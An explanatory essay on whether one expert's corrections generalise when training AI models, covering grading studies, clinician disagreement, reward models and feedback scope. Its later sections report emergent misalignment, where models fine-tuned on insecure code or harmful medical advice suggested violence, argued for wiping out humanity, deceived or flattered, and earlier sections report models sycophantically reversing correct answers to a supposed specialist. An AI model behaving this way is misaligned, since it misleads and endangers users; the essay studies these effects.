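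In a blind test, ten current or former members of the course staff preferred the trained model's comments to those of GPT-4o, a much larger general model, by 56.8% to 40.2%. An earlier version trained only to imitate comments from past courses was rated no more insightful than GPT-4o, so the model seems to have learned something from the preferences that it had not learned from the past comments alone.

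The classroom results were less impressive. In the last round, assistants chose the trained model's comment 27.5% of the time and GPT-4o's 13.8%, and wrote their own the other 58.7%. That last share rose and fell between assignments with no clear trend. The problems and graders changed each time, so these figures can't show whether the model was getting closer to what the assistants wanted.

The study doesn't show that a model can learn one teacher's standard either. Each course had more than ten assistants, and the model learned from all of them together. Since a single assistant graded each problem, the researchers could have trained and tested a separate model for each assistant, though with far fewer examples for each model. They also didn't measure whether students learned more from the comments, so the blind test shows only what the staff preferred.

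### Models that give in to an expert

A model may change its answer when an expert objects without learning anything about the expert's standard. In November 2026, Tang and Lin, in *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, measured how often models change their answers after such objections and whether the changes improve the answers. They asked models 1,989 yes-or-no questions about medicine, science and law, each with an excerpt meant to contain the answer. After the model answered, they asked it to reconsider, either without giving it a new opinion, after telling it that another assistant disagreed, or after telling it that an assistant specialised in the subject disagreed.

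The five main models reversed 1,887 answers after the supposed specialist disagreed, and 1,322 of these reversals (70%) turned a right answer into a wrong one. This is partly because the models got 83% to 90% of the questions right at first, so reversing answers at random would have done harm even more often. The models did reverse wrong answers more readily than right ones, but not by enough to prevent most reversals from being harmful.

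Tang and Lin derive how large the difference must be. If a model gets a fraction *a* of its first answers right, reversals improve its accuracy only when

(reversal rate for wrong answers) / (reversal rate for right answers) > *a* / (1 − *a*)

To improve, a model that starts at 90% must be more than nine times as likely to reverse a wrong answer as a right one. The table gives the results for specialist disagreement. The last two models answered a smaller set of questions with different prompts, so their figures aren't directly comparable with the rest.

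| Model | Right at first | Right answers reversed | Wrong answers reversed | Ratio | Ratio needed | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 87.0% | 16.9% | 28.2% | 1.7 | 6.7 | −11.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 23.3% | 26.1% | 1.1 | 5.8 | −16.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 89.7% | 10.2% | 22.6% | 2.2 | 8.7 | −6.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.0% | 15.5% | 62.0% | 4.0 | 4.9 | −2.3 |
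| Mistral-7B | 87.7% | 11.4% | 65.6% | 5.8 | 7.1 | −1.9 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 89.2% | 12.6% | 22.2% | 1.8 | 8.3 | −8.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.2% | 1.4% | 14.8% | 11.0 | 8.3 | +0.4 |

The specialist label caused only part of the damage. It made four of the five main models reverse more answers than anonymous disagreement did, but its effect on accuracy ranged from a loss of 5.2 points for GPT-4o-mini to a gain of 2.4 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Claude Sonnet 4 lost accuracy mainly because someone disagreed, whoever it was. When both sources gave the same argument in otherwise identical prompts, the label still raised reversals by 4 to 6 percentage points in three older models and by about 2 points on average in four newer ones.

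The design exaggerates how harmful it would be to listen to a real expert. The supposed specialist was another AI assistant that always gave the opposite answer, so it was wrong every time the model was right. A competent physician would usually agree with a correct answer, so their objections would be much more informative. Although the experiment shows that models can't reliably tell justified objections from unjustified ones, it isn't evidence that they should ignore experts.

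When the specialist gave no argument, telling three models to change their answer only if the excerpt supported the change cut their harmful reversals from 171 to 76 in total. The instruction helped less when the specialist gave an argument. Developers can mistake a model's agreement for evidence of learning. If a physician says an answer is wrong and the model apologises and rewrites it, the developer still has to test the model on new cases without showing it the objection.

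Tang and Lin's formula also applies to an expert who overrules a model. Suppose a physician gets 90% of yes-or-no questions right and makes mistakes independently of the model. The physician will overrule 90% of the model's wrong answers and 10% of its right ones, a ratio of nine. At that ratio, the physician corrects as many answers as they spoil if the model is right 90% of the time. If the model is right 95% of the time, always accepting the physician's verdict would lower accuracy to 90%.

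## Whether one expert's feedback holds for other people

The third premise is that the expert's standard holds for other people, including colleagues who might have done the correcting instead and the much larger number of people who will use the model. Even a model that copied one physician perfectly could give answers that other physicians would reject.

### Eleven consultants and the same 60 patients

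The most direct test of the premise comes from intensive care. In *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making*, Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues (2023) asked whether it matters which consultant's judgement a hospital builds its software on. Eleven consultants at a Glasgow hospital had each labelled the same 60 patient records from A (relatively stable) to E (severe cardiovascular instability). Each record gave six figures: the doses of two drugs that raise blood pressure, the blood pressure, the heart rate, the blood oxygen level and the share of oxygen in the air supplied.

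The researchers trained a separate classifier on each consultant's labels, then ran all 11 on 2,600 records from HiRID, a Swiss intensive care database. Half the records came from the hour before a patient left the unit alive, and half from the hour before a patient died there.

The average kappa between pairs of classifiers was 0.255. Individual pairs ranged from −0.01, which is no better than chance, to 0.48. Agreement was lower for patients who went home or to another ward (Fleiss' kappa 0.174) than for patients who died (0.267). The researchers suggest that consultants agree more about who is dying than about who can leave, but caution that the consultants had given few patients an E.

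The difference between two of the consultants' standards carried over to the classifiers trained on their labels. Of the 60 patients, consultant 2 gave an E to six and a C to two, while consultant 8 gave an E to one and a C to 22. On the Swiss records, the classifier trained on consultant 2's labels gave an E to 11.2% of patients, and the one trained on consultant 8's labels gave it to 1.5%. A hospital using the first classifier would therefore get more than seven times as many alarms as one using the second.

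All the classifiers were trained on the same 60 records, so their differences come mainly from the labels. But 60 is a tiny training set, and a handful of different labels can change a classifier's rules a good deal. Consultant 8's classifier had only one patient labelled E to learn from. Fleiss' kappa fell from 0.383 on the Glasgow records to 0.236 on the Swiss ones. Some of that fall may reflect the different mix of patients, and some may come from classifiers amplifying small disagreements. The researchers also couldn't tell how much two classifiers would differ if both had learned from the same consultant's labels for different patients. So 0.255 is good evidence that one consultant's classifier can't replace another's, but a poor estimate of how much the consultants' standards differ.

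Much of the disagreement about dying patients was also about where to put the cut-off. In a second test, Sylolypavan and colleagues averaged each classifier's labels over a patient's last five hours. Under strict cut-offs, an average had to be worse than D to count as a prediction of death and exactly A to count as a prediction of discharge. Under lenient cut-offs, D or worse counted as death and C or better as discharge. Switching from strict to lenient cut-offs raised Fleiss' kappa from 0.326 to 0.579 for patients who died, but only from 0.211 to 0.294 for those who were discharged.

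### Is there a super expert?

When experts disagree, organisations often defer to the most senior one. Sylolypavan and colleagues doubt that intensive care always has a "super expert" who deserves this deference. They could not test this directly because the labels were anonymous, so they checked whether the classifiers that best reproduced their own consultant's labels also did best on the Swiss records. The correlation was 0.51, which they considered too weak to support the idea of a super expert. With the hourly data, it was 0.64 under strict cut-offs and −0.51 under lenient ones.

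This is an odd test of seniority because, like the Weiss and Shanteau index, it rewards a consistent rule whether or not the rule is any good. The result suggests that a developer can't find the best consultant by looking for the most predictable one, though a best consultant may still exist.

The researchers then trained a classifier on the majority vote of all 11 consultants, which scored only 0.254 on the Swiss records. A classifier trained on the majority vote of just the consultants whose labels a classifier could learn well scored 0.438, better than almost every individual consultant's classifier. The selective vote also did better on the hourly data, though only slightly under the lenient cut-offs. Sylolypavan and colleagues therefore advise developers to check how learnable each expert's labels are before combining them.

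The advice is sensible, but these scores support it only weakly. The score is the share of records that a classifier got right, and half the patients had left alive, so a program that gave everyone an A would have scored 0.5. The test counted every B, C or D as a mistake, which penalised cautious consultants. The most learnable labels included those of consultants 2 and 4, whose classifiers were the most likely to call a patient fit for discharge. The selective vote may have scored highest because its members used the extreme labels more often.

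Removing people from a vote can also change the result. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* reports that dropping the least consistent raters from a dataset flipped the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. A developer who keeps only the consistent experts may be choosing a standard without meaning to.

### Models that learn the annotator

A language model reads whole sentences, so it can pick up an expert's habits, whereas a classifier with six inputs can learn little about a consultant beyond how they weigh those six figures. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (2019), Geva, Goldberg and Berant found early evidence of this in three sets of questions that paid workers had written to test language understanding. Telling the model BERT who had written each question raised its accuracy on all three sets, by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. BERT could often identify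 the writer without being told. One person had written 24% of the examples in OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, and BERT recognised that person's work with an F1 score (which combines missed cases and false alarms) of 0.8.

Geva and colleagues then tested BERT on questions by people whose work it had never seen. On OpenBookQA, accuracy fell for all five groups of new writers, by 12 to 23 points compared with a random split of the same size. To check whether those writers' questions were just harder, the researchers moved some of a given writer's questions into the training data. Accuracy on that writer's remaining questions quickly rose by 10 to 20 points, so BERT had lacked exposure to the writer's habits rather than knowledge of the science. The effect was marginal in MNLI, which has 380 writers and about 400,000 examples.

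These workers wrote the examples, so the closest parallel is an expert who supplies demonstrations. More recently, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) studied judgements. In *Beyond Demographics*, they fine-tuned Llama 3 on 147,297 ratings from 2,614 Americans of how polite, offensive, intimate, positive or safe a text was. When the model received a rater's identification number, it predicted that person's ratings of new texts much better than it could from the text alone. Unsurprisingly, the identification numbers did not improve its predictions for people whose ratings it had never seen.

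Surprisingly, age, gender, race and education didn't improve predictions for new people either. These details had helped with raters in the training data, but mainly those whose combination was unique, so the model was apparently using the details to identify individuals. A developer therefore shouldn't expect a model to work out from an expert's background which other people will share the expert's judgements. However, Orlikowski and colleagues used only four broad characteristics, and a professional specialism might be more informative.

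### Single graders and agreed labels

Medical imaging allows a cleaner comparison between one expert and several, because experts can look at the same picture again and argue about it. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017), three retina specialists graded 1,958 photographs for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the eye's blood vessels. They first worked alone, then discussed every disagreement until they reached a consensus.

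Each specialist working alone had caught between 74% and 82% of the cases that were moderate or worse by that consensus, and had raised false alarms on only about 1% of the other photographs. A majority vote of the three caught 88%. The specialists identified the remaining 12% only through discussion. They had sometimes mistaken dust on the camera lens for disease, or disagreed about whether a red dot was a bulging vessel or a small bleed. The same people supplied the individual grades and the consensus, so these were mostly errors that a specialist acknowledged once a colleague had pointed them out.

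One disagreement arose instead because some specialists, when judging swelling near the centre of the retina, had counted fatty deposits up to twice as far out as the protocol allowed. Reading the protocol resolved this disagreement, which looking more carefully would not have done.

Krause and colleagues tuned and tested their model with consensus grades, but trained it on 1.6 million images with ordinary grades. Their study therefore shows why a developer should check a model against more than one person's grades, but it doesn't show how a model trained on one specialist's grades would compare with one trained on consensus grades.

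*GastroHUN an Endoscopy Dataset of Complete Systematic Screening Protocol for the Stomach* (Bravo, Frias and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to that comparison. Four doctors independently labelled 8,834 images by which of 22 parts of the stomach they showed. A model trained only on images that two trainee specialists had labelled alike reached an F1 score of 87.05%. The best model trained on one person's labels had more images but reached 84.82%. The loss from relying on one person was small in this task, where every usable image has a right answer. Some of the gap may come from dropping the disputed images, which were probably the least clear ones.

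A model can sometimes agree with other experts more than with the one whose labels it learned from. *Fluid and White Matter Suppression contrasts MRI improves Deep Learning detection* describes a model that learned to find multiple sclerosis lesions from one annotator's markings. Its median F1 score was 0.615 against that annotator and 0.667 against an expert consensus. Two other versions, which each used one type of scan instead of two, also scored higher against the consensus, though for one of them the difference could easily be due to chance. The model may have averaged out the annotator's slips, as the linear models of judges did. But if the consensus left out doubtful lesions, it was also easier to match.

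One expert's markings transfer better to some experts than to others. In *Disentangling Preference and Ambiguity for Controllable Medical Lesion Segmentation*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) used scans on which several experts had outlined the same lesions. A model trained on one expert's outlines matched a second expert better when the two already drew similar outlines. A developer with only one expert cannot tell how similar other experts' outlines would be.

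Some developers train a model on one expert's judgments without first checking whether other experts agree. The skin model in *Artificial Intelligence Predicts Fitzpatrick Skin Type, Pigmentation, Redness, and Wrinkle Severity* was trained on 18,310 labels from a single dermatologist, who rated 3,662 photographs on five scales. Its developers say that dermatologists' time is expensive, and they leave the comparison with other dermatologists to a future study.

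### Why InstructGPT's raters are weak evidence

The best-known evidence that feedback holds for other people comes from InstructGPT, the model with which OpenAI popularised training on human feedback. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors to write and rank answers, and a separate group who supplied no training data. The second group preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of its predecessor, GPT-3, at about the same rate as the first group did.

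The full version of *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports a second test. The researchers divided the original raters into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time, and tested them on the fifth. The reward models predicted the choices of unseen raters with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the raters they had learned from.

Both results show that feedback from one group of people can hold for a similar group. But neither test used a reward model trained on one person, which would probably do worse. When around 30 people supply the training data, one rater's dislike of bulleted lists has little influence because the others don't share it or have the opposite taste, but nothing counteracts it when that rater supplies all the data.

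A rough calculation shows how much better a model of the majority would predict a new rater's choices than a copy of one rater would. The original raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so a perfect copy of one typical rater would match another equally often. OpenAI's actual reward models did slightly worse, matching new raters 69.6% of the time. Suppose that every comparison has an answer most raters favour, and that each rater independently gives that answer with probability *p*. Two raters then agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², which equals 0.726 when *p* is about 0.84. A perfect model of the majority would therefore match a new rater about 84% of the time. In reality some comparisons are harder than others, so 84% is only a guide.

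The comparison with GPT-3 was also easy to judge. GPT-3 often failed to follow the user's instructions, and on tasks that should have used only the information supplied, it made things up 41% of the time, compared with 21% for InstructGPT. Raters with different tastes would notice such failures. It is less clear whether they would agree on which of two competent answers is better, and Ouyang and colleagues say that inputs on which people disagree need more study.

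The new raters had not taken the screening test that the original raters had passed, which makes the result a little more impressive. But they came from the same vendors, and they agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, even more often than the original raters did. Raters who share a background or instructions can agree because they make the same mistake. Ouyang and colleagues noticed that InstructGPT sometimes hedged on simple questions, and they suspect this was partly because they had told raters to reward humility. Other raters with the same instructions might have approved of the hedging. An earlier OpenAI paper, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same pool of people who trained it, since training rewards the model for exploiting that pool's quirks.

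### Separating shared from personal preferences

Some reward models try to learn separately what people have in common and how each person differs:

*r*ᵤ(*x*, *y*) = *s*(*x*, *y*) + *d*ᵤ(*x*, *y*)

Here *r*ᵤ is the reward that user *u* would give answer *y* to question *x*, *s* is the part everyone shares, and *d*ᵤ is that user's departure from it. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026), which applies the idea to image generation, penalises large departures. Someone who has made only a few choices therefore gets predictions based mostly on what other people like.

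With corrections from only one expert, a developer observes only the sum of *s* and *d*ᵤ, and any split with the same sum fits the data equally well. Training a general model on those corrections treats the whole sum as *s*.

How much harm this does depends on the size of the personal part. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) tried to measure it in two large datasets of people's choices between AI answers, PRISM (participants from 75 countries) and Community Alignment (participants from five). An existing reward model predicted 64% of choices in a sample from Community Alignment. Adding a shared part learned from the dataset raised this to 67%. Then removing each user's personal part changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

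The shared part also worked for 60 people whose choices were not used in training, improving on the existing reward model by 2.9 points. Personalising the model for these people never helped, and doing so with only five choices from each person lowered accuracy by 1.2 points.

Taken at face value, this is encouraging for anyone who relies on one expert, because it suggests that most of what a model learns from one person is also true of others. But the model predicted only 67% of the choices correctly, and some of its errors may reflect personal tastes that it failed to capture. To check whether the method could detect such tastes, Eldagla and colleagues planted artificial ones in the PRISM data, and accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. They acknowledge that real preferences could be weaker or take a different form.

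The method may have missed something because it relied on the existing reward model's internal description of each answer, and that model applied a single standard to everybody. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, found that such descriptions can lack the features on which people differ. They simulated users who each liked or disliked 13 features of an answer, such as its length or number of adverbs. A reward model trained without distinguishing between raters gained nothing from being adapted to a new user. A model that learned its features from data recording which rater made each choice could adapt, and it predicted about 70% of a new user's choices after seeing ten examples. Real people would probably be harder to predict, because the simulated users had the kind of preferences that the paper's method assumes.

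A reward model that learns from one expert is likely to miss what that expert overlooks. If the expert is a physician who never pays attention to reading level, the corrections won't train the reward model to represent it, even though it may matter most to a patient who struggles with long words.

The earlier evidence for large personal differences has also weakened. Eldagla and colleagues found a formatting error in the published code for LoRe, a leading personalisation method, that put brackets and quotation marks around every rejected answer. The model could therefore identify the preferred answer by its lack of brackets. Correcting the error cut the model's accuracy from about 98% to about 59%.

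The shared part learned from one population may not hold for another. When the researchers applied the shared part from PRISM to Community Alignment, it predicted choices less well than the original reward model. If preferences learned from about a thousand people in many countries transfer this poorly to another large group, a developer should not assume that one physician's preferences will transfer better.

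### What theory guarantees with one rater

Barreto and colleagues also derived a limit on how far a reward model's average error on its training data can differ from its average error across all users. Suppose *m* raters, drawn at random from the users, each judge *n* pairs of answers. With probability at least 1 − *δ*, the difference is no more than

(1 / 3*m*) · [*g* + √(*g*² + 18*gm*(*W*/*n* + *B*))]

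where *g* = ln(2/*δ*), *W* is how much the error varies between one rater's judgements, and *B* is how much the average error varies between raters. More judgements per rater shrink *W*/*n*, but they leave *B* untouched. The formula has the same structure as the standard error in generalizability theory, and it extends the point from measuring a model to training one.

If *B* is 0.02 and each rater supplies unlimited judgements, the limit at 95% confidence is about 0.05 with 100 raters and 0.30 with ten. With one rater it is about 2.5, which guarantees nothing, because the error always lies between 0 and 1 and two such numbers can't differ by more than 1. One rater's data, however plentiful, therefore cannot rule out that a model trained on it will serve other people badly, though this doesn't prove that it will. A developer needs some other reason to believe that the corrections will hold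 for other people, and that reason will depend on what the expert corrected.

### A wrong dose, a cautious tone and a short story

Suppose a model tells someone with arthritis to take methotrexate every day. The correct schedule is once a week, and daily doses can kill. Nearly every physician would make the same correction, because they all learned the same pharmacology and evidence of harm to patients would resolve any disagreement. A physician who had missed the mistake would accept the correction once a colleague pointed it out, as the retina specialists did with dust on the lens. One expert's feedback on errors like this should therefore hold for almost everyone. The exception is when the expert's feedback contains an error shared by the whole profession, because other physicians would accept it just as readily.

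An expert's preference for a cautious tone holds less well for other people. If the physician rewrites the ibuprofen answer to open with a stern warning, colleagues will agree that the danger exists but may disagree about how sternly to put it, as the three psychiatrists did about reminders that a model is not a professional. The right tone also depends on the reader. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, notes that people may prefer a cautious answer in a safety-critical field but dislike it in casual conversation. A physician whose patients mostly take blood thinners may choose a tone that suits them but is too alarming for a healthy runner.

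Evidence about outcomes can settle part of that disagreement. A developer could show the stern version to some readers and a milder one to others, then count how many in each group avoid ibuprofen and how many give up on pain relief altogether. But if the stern version prevents a few bleeds and leaves many more people in pain, someone still has to decide whether preventing the bleeds justifies the added pain.

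It may be impossible to check a literary preference against an outcome. A novelist who cuts most of the adjectives from a model's short story may be applying a standard refined over decades, and another novelist of equal standing might put them back. Reader ratings would show which version is more popular, but neither novelist has to accept popularity as the test. Pooling their feedback would not necessarily help. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) points out that when one user prefers a formal answer and another a casual one, a single reward model scores the two answers about equally and satisfies neither user. Training on one novelist's feedback produces a definite style, which suits readers who have chosen it, but a general model would give that style by default to everyone who asks for a story.

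One correction can mix all these elements. If the physician rewrites the methotrexate answer from scratch, fine-tuning on it teaches the model the right schedule along with the physician's level of caution and prose style. If the physician instead writes "methotrexate for arthritis is weekly, never daily", the developer can train the model on that fact, which other physicians would accept, and let someone else decide the tone.

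## Whether corrections carry over to new tasks

A physician might correct 2,000 of a general model's answers about medicines. Users will also ask the model about skin rashes, tenancy law and spreadsheets, and the physician's corrections may change those answers too. The fourth premise is that these changes will improve the answers. This is true only if the expert's judgement is also sound on the new tasks and the model learns what the expert meant to teach.

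### Good on one case, poor on the next

In *Medical Problem Solving* (1978), Elstein, Shulman and Sprafka concluded that success in diagnosis depended mostly on knowledge of the particular problem. They had set out to identify the general problem-solving skill that researchers then assumed good diagnosticians could apply to any patient. They asked physicians to diagnose simulated patients while thinking aloud. Physicians whom colleagues considered outstanding reasoned in much the same way as the others, and each physician's performance varied a great deal from case to case, which Elstein called case specificity.

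In *Knowledge and clinical problem‐solving* (1985), Norman, Tugwell and colleagues described very low correlations between scores on different problems as a consistent finding. The correlations are typically between 0.1 and 0.3. At 0.2, a doctor's score on one case accounts for only 4% of the variation in scores on another.

Averaging over several cases gives a better estimate. If every pair of cases correlates at *r*, the reliability of an average over *k* cases is

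*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

With *r* at 0.2, reliability is 0.71 for ten cases and 0.80 for 16. With *r* at 0.1, it takes 36 cases to reach 0.80. This is one reason medical schools now examine students on many short cases instead of a few long ones. However, the formula assumes that future cases will resemble the ones in the test. A physician's judgments of 16 answers about kidney drugs could show that the physician judges such answers well, but they would be poor evidence of how well the physician judges answers about rashes.

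The low correlations make doctors look less consistent across cases than they are, because a score on a single case depends partly on chance. If doctors' scores would correlate at only 0.5 when they repeated the same case, an observed correlation of 0.2 between two cases would imply a correlation of 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4 between their underlying abilities. The studies also compared medically trained people with one another. A cardiologist still knows more about kidney drugs than a lawyer does, but may have no advantage over other doctors on that subject, and that advantage was the reason for trusting this one person's corrections.

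An expert's corrections are less reliable outside their speciality, where they have had less of the practice and feedback that produce skill. A cardiologist's correction to an answer about a rash looks the same as their correction to one about a heart drug, and a reward model will learn from both. A developer can reduce the number of poor corrections in the training data by letting the expert skip unfamiliar questions and recording the subject of every correction, but the model may still apply what it learned about heart drugs to rashes.

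### Four lessons from one correction

Suppose a user asks what dose of gabapentin people take for nerve pain, and the model replies with a standard dose. The kidneys remove gabapentin from the body, so if someone's kidneys work poorly, a standard dose can build up and cause drowsiness and confusion. A physician rewrites the answer to begin with "Before I suggest a dose, do you have any kidney problems?"

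At least four rules fit this correction:

1. Ask about the kidneys before giving a dose of gabapentin.
2. Before giving a dose of any drug, ask for missing facts that affect it.
3. Be more cautious about everything.
4. Write like this physician, for example by opening with "Before I suggest".

The physician probably meant the second rule, but the correction is not evidence for it over the other three. By Bayes' theorem, evidence changes the odds between two rules only if it is more likely under one than the other. If the correction is equally likely under all four, the odds stay the same, and what the model learns depends on its existing tendencies. A hundred more corrections of gabapentin answers with the same fault would hardly help.

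Questions where the rules lead to different answers are much more informative. The table shows what a model would do if it had learned only one of the rules.

| New question | Rule 1 | Rule 2 | Rule 3 | Rule 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What dose of paracetamol can my child have? | Gives a dose | Asks for the child's weight | Gives a long list of warnings | Opens with "Before I suggest a dose" |
| What dose of gabapentin is usual? (The user has already given normal kidney results and every other relevant fact.) | Asks about the kidneys anyway | Gives a dose | Gives a long list of warnings | Opens with "Before I suggest a dose" |
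| How long should I boil an egg? | Answers | Answers | Warns about burns and salmonella | Opens with "Before I suggest a time" |

If the physician asks for the child's weight in the first case and approves a direct answer in the other two, only the second rule fits all three judgements. Two of those are approvals. An expert who sees only bad answers has nothing to approve, so the model gets no evidence about where the new behaviour should stop.

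A model can learn a mixture of rules, and it may need many examples of each kind. The physician could also have meant something in between, such as asking about kidney function for every drug the kidneys remove. But a developer with time for 100 more corrections will learn more by spreading them over cases like these than by collecting 100 more on gabapentin.

### Verbal feedback applied too widely

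An expert can avoid some of the guesswork by stating the rule, but the model still has to work out where the rule applies. In *RLVF*, Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024) studied feedback such as "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss". When they put a sentence like this in a model's prompt, the model also followed it in answers where it was irrelevant. With the existing methods they tested, models that followed the feedback more closely where it applied also tended to follow it more where it didn't.

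Their method, C3PO, generates contrasting cases automatically:

1. GPT-4 lists the kinds of request to which the feedback might apply. For each kind, it writes some prompts that are in scope and some that are near scope, meaning that they look related but should get the same answer as before.
2. The developers add out-of-scope prompts from an unrelated dataset.
3. The model answers all the prompts as usual, then revises only its in-scope answers to follow the feedback.
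4. Training teaches the model to prefer the revised answers for the in-scope prompts and to keep its original answers for the rest.

The quantity that training minimises has one term for each kind of prompt:

*L* = *L*(DPO, in scope) + *λ*₁ *L*(SFT, out of scope) + *λ*₂ *L*(SFT, near scope)

DPO stands for direct preference optimisation and SFT for supervised fine-tuning. The two values of *λ* set how strongly training preserves the old behaviour. In the kidney example, a request for a gabapentin dose would be in scope, "How does gabapentin relieve nerve pain?" would be near scope, and the boiled egg would be out of scope.

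Stephan and colleagues tested 100 pieces of feedback. Models trained with C3PO followed the feedback about as well as models that had it in their prompts, and overgeneralised 30% less. For a developer with an expert, the weakness is that GPT-4's output determines where the feedback applies. If GPT-4 limits the physician's rule to prescription drugs, training will teach the model not to apply it to paracetamol. The physician could prevent this by reading the near-scope prompts, which would take far less time than writing them.

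### Learning the wrong cue

More recent models still apply behaviours in situations where they don't belong. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) report in *Chunky Post-Training* that Claude Haiku 4.5, when asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, said this was incorrect and then gave 13 as the correct answer. They suspect that such mistakes come from incidental patterns in training data. To test this, they studied Tülu 3, an open model whose training data is public.

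About 250 of Tülu 3's roughly 940,000 training prompts were questions that wrongly assumed someone had invented something, such as when James Watt invented the airplane. The model learned to reply that Watt did not invent the airplane. But it had learned to respond to the form of the question, so it also began to deny that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, which he did.

Murray and colleagues then trained versions of the model on different mixtures of data. Removing the false-invention questions reduced the mistaken denials, and so did adding questions of the same form about true inventions. Every version still rejected more than 90% of the false claims, so the contrasting examples removed the unwanted lesson without much damage to the intended one. This is direct evidence that a developer should include cases in which the physician approves a dose as well as cases in which they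 object.

An expert's vocabulary can become a cue too. The word "elucidate" appeared about 2,000 times in Tülu 3's data, 85% of them in one set of coding exercises. The model sometimes answered formally worded questions with unrequested code. If one physician writes all the corrections, any of their habits may appear alongside the behaviour they are trying to teach.

*Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026) compared three medical models with general models from the same families. The results suggest that models pick up a profession's manner as well as its knowledge. The six models' answers were about equally risky on average, scoring 1.24 to 1.43 on a scale from 0 to 5. But the two medical models that had received further training on biomedical texts said less about dosing and were more overconfident than their general counterparts. The third, trained on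 curated conversations with patients, also said less about dosing but was not more overconfident. With only three pairs, other differences between the models could explain this, but it fits the idea that the form of the training data affects what a model learns from it.

### When narrow training changes a model broadly

A 2025 experiment suggests that a model can draw a broad lesson from narrow data. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. Afterwards, the model sometimes gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. For example, it suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for wiping out humanity. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

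Kaplan (2026) points out in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* that training on the same code had little effect when Betley's group presented it as having an educational purpose, so the code alone does not explain the result. One explanation is that the model learned to act like the kind of assistant that would slip flawed code to an unsuspecting user, although researchers still disagree about the cause.

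The size of the effect varies enormously. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets known to cause it and measured eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and dangerous advice. They expressed each change as a share of how much worse the model could have become:

change = (rate after training − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

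The average change ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, with no clear relation to model size. Each model had only one training run per dataset. The Qwen3.8-27B figure may also be misleading, because the training method could adjust only part of that model's network.

For 12 of the datasets, Domingues and colleagues also trained each model on the same prompts with good answers. This caused almost no misbehaviour, so training on narrow data is not dangerous in itself, and a developer whose expert gives sound corrections has less reason to worry about this effect. However, none of the eight measures would detect a model that had started to copy a physician's phrasing or add needless warnings.

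Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, fine-tuned models on people's answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. The most downvoted answers made the models misbehave more broadly, but so did the most upvoted answers, to a lesser extent. Fine-tuning may sometimes weaken a model's earlier safety training even when the new answers are good.

Training a model on bad medical advice seems to cause misalignment on other tasks more readily than training it on bad code. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), training on insecure code caused significant misalignment in 28% of runs, while training on reckless medical advice caused it in all 12 models tested. Stopping early would have avoided 71% of the cases with code, but with medical advice the models became misaligned before they had learned 90% of the task. This is probably because many of the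 test questions concerned safety and harm, which are close to the subject of medical advice. Some of the misalignment that appears to carry over to unrelated tasks may therefore have carried over only to a related topic.

An expert's mistakes will probably be a minority of the corrections. Kaplan varied the share of subtly harmful answers in a set of medical advice from none to all. As the share rose, Llama 3.1 8B became steadily more self-interested and more willing to help with harmful requests. Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before it answers, seemed unaffected until 90% of the advice was harmful. But with its reasoning switched off, the same trained model got steadily worse as the share rose. A developer checking whether an expert's errors have carried over to other tasks should therefore test the model with reasoning on and off. These datasets contained bad advice by design, and a competent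 physician's honest mistakes may not have the same effect.

### Predicting how far a behaviour will spread

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found that the spread follows a fairly regular pattern. They trained five models to give unsafe advice or excessive flattery in one field, then measured how often the models did the same in others. The two rates were related approximately by

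Φ⁻¹(rate in the new field) = *α* + *β* Φ⁻¹(rate in the training field)

where Φ⁻¹ is the normal-curve conversion from the formula for radiologists' cut-offs. For unsafe advice that spread from medicine to do-it-yourself repairs, one line fitted all five models closely (*R*² = 0.97).

Changing the learning rate, the length of training or the amount of regularisation mostly moved a model along the line. These settings reduced the spread mainly by making the model learn less of the original behaviour. The slope *β*, however, depended on which layers training could change. It was 0.63 when training changed only the first three layers and 0.37 when it changed only the last three.

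Suppose half of a model's medical advice and 10% of its repair advice are unsafe. If further training raises the medical rate to 84%, the repair rate rises to about 26% with the steeper slope and 18% with the shallower one. The same method might help a developer teach a model a physician's standard for medical answers without changing its answers about repairs, though Mukherjee and colleagues tested it only on bad behaviour.

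Flattery spread almost completely to other subjects, whichever layers the training changed. A model that learned to flatter people who asked about law did so about as often when they asked about money or sport. The pattern for flattery also predicted the behaviour of models left out of the calculation better than the pattern for unsafe advice did, with a median *R*² of 0.94 compared with 0.67. Flattery may spread so widely because it is a way of treating people, which can fit any subject. If so, a physician's tone may affect more of the model's answers than the physician's knowledge of drugs does. That would be unfortunate, because physicians are more likely to disagree about tone.

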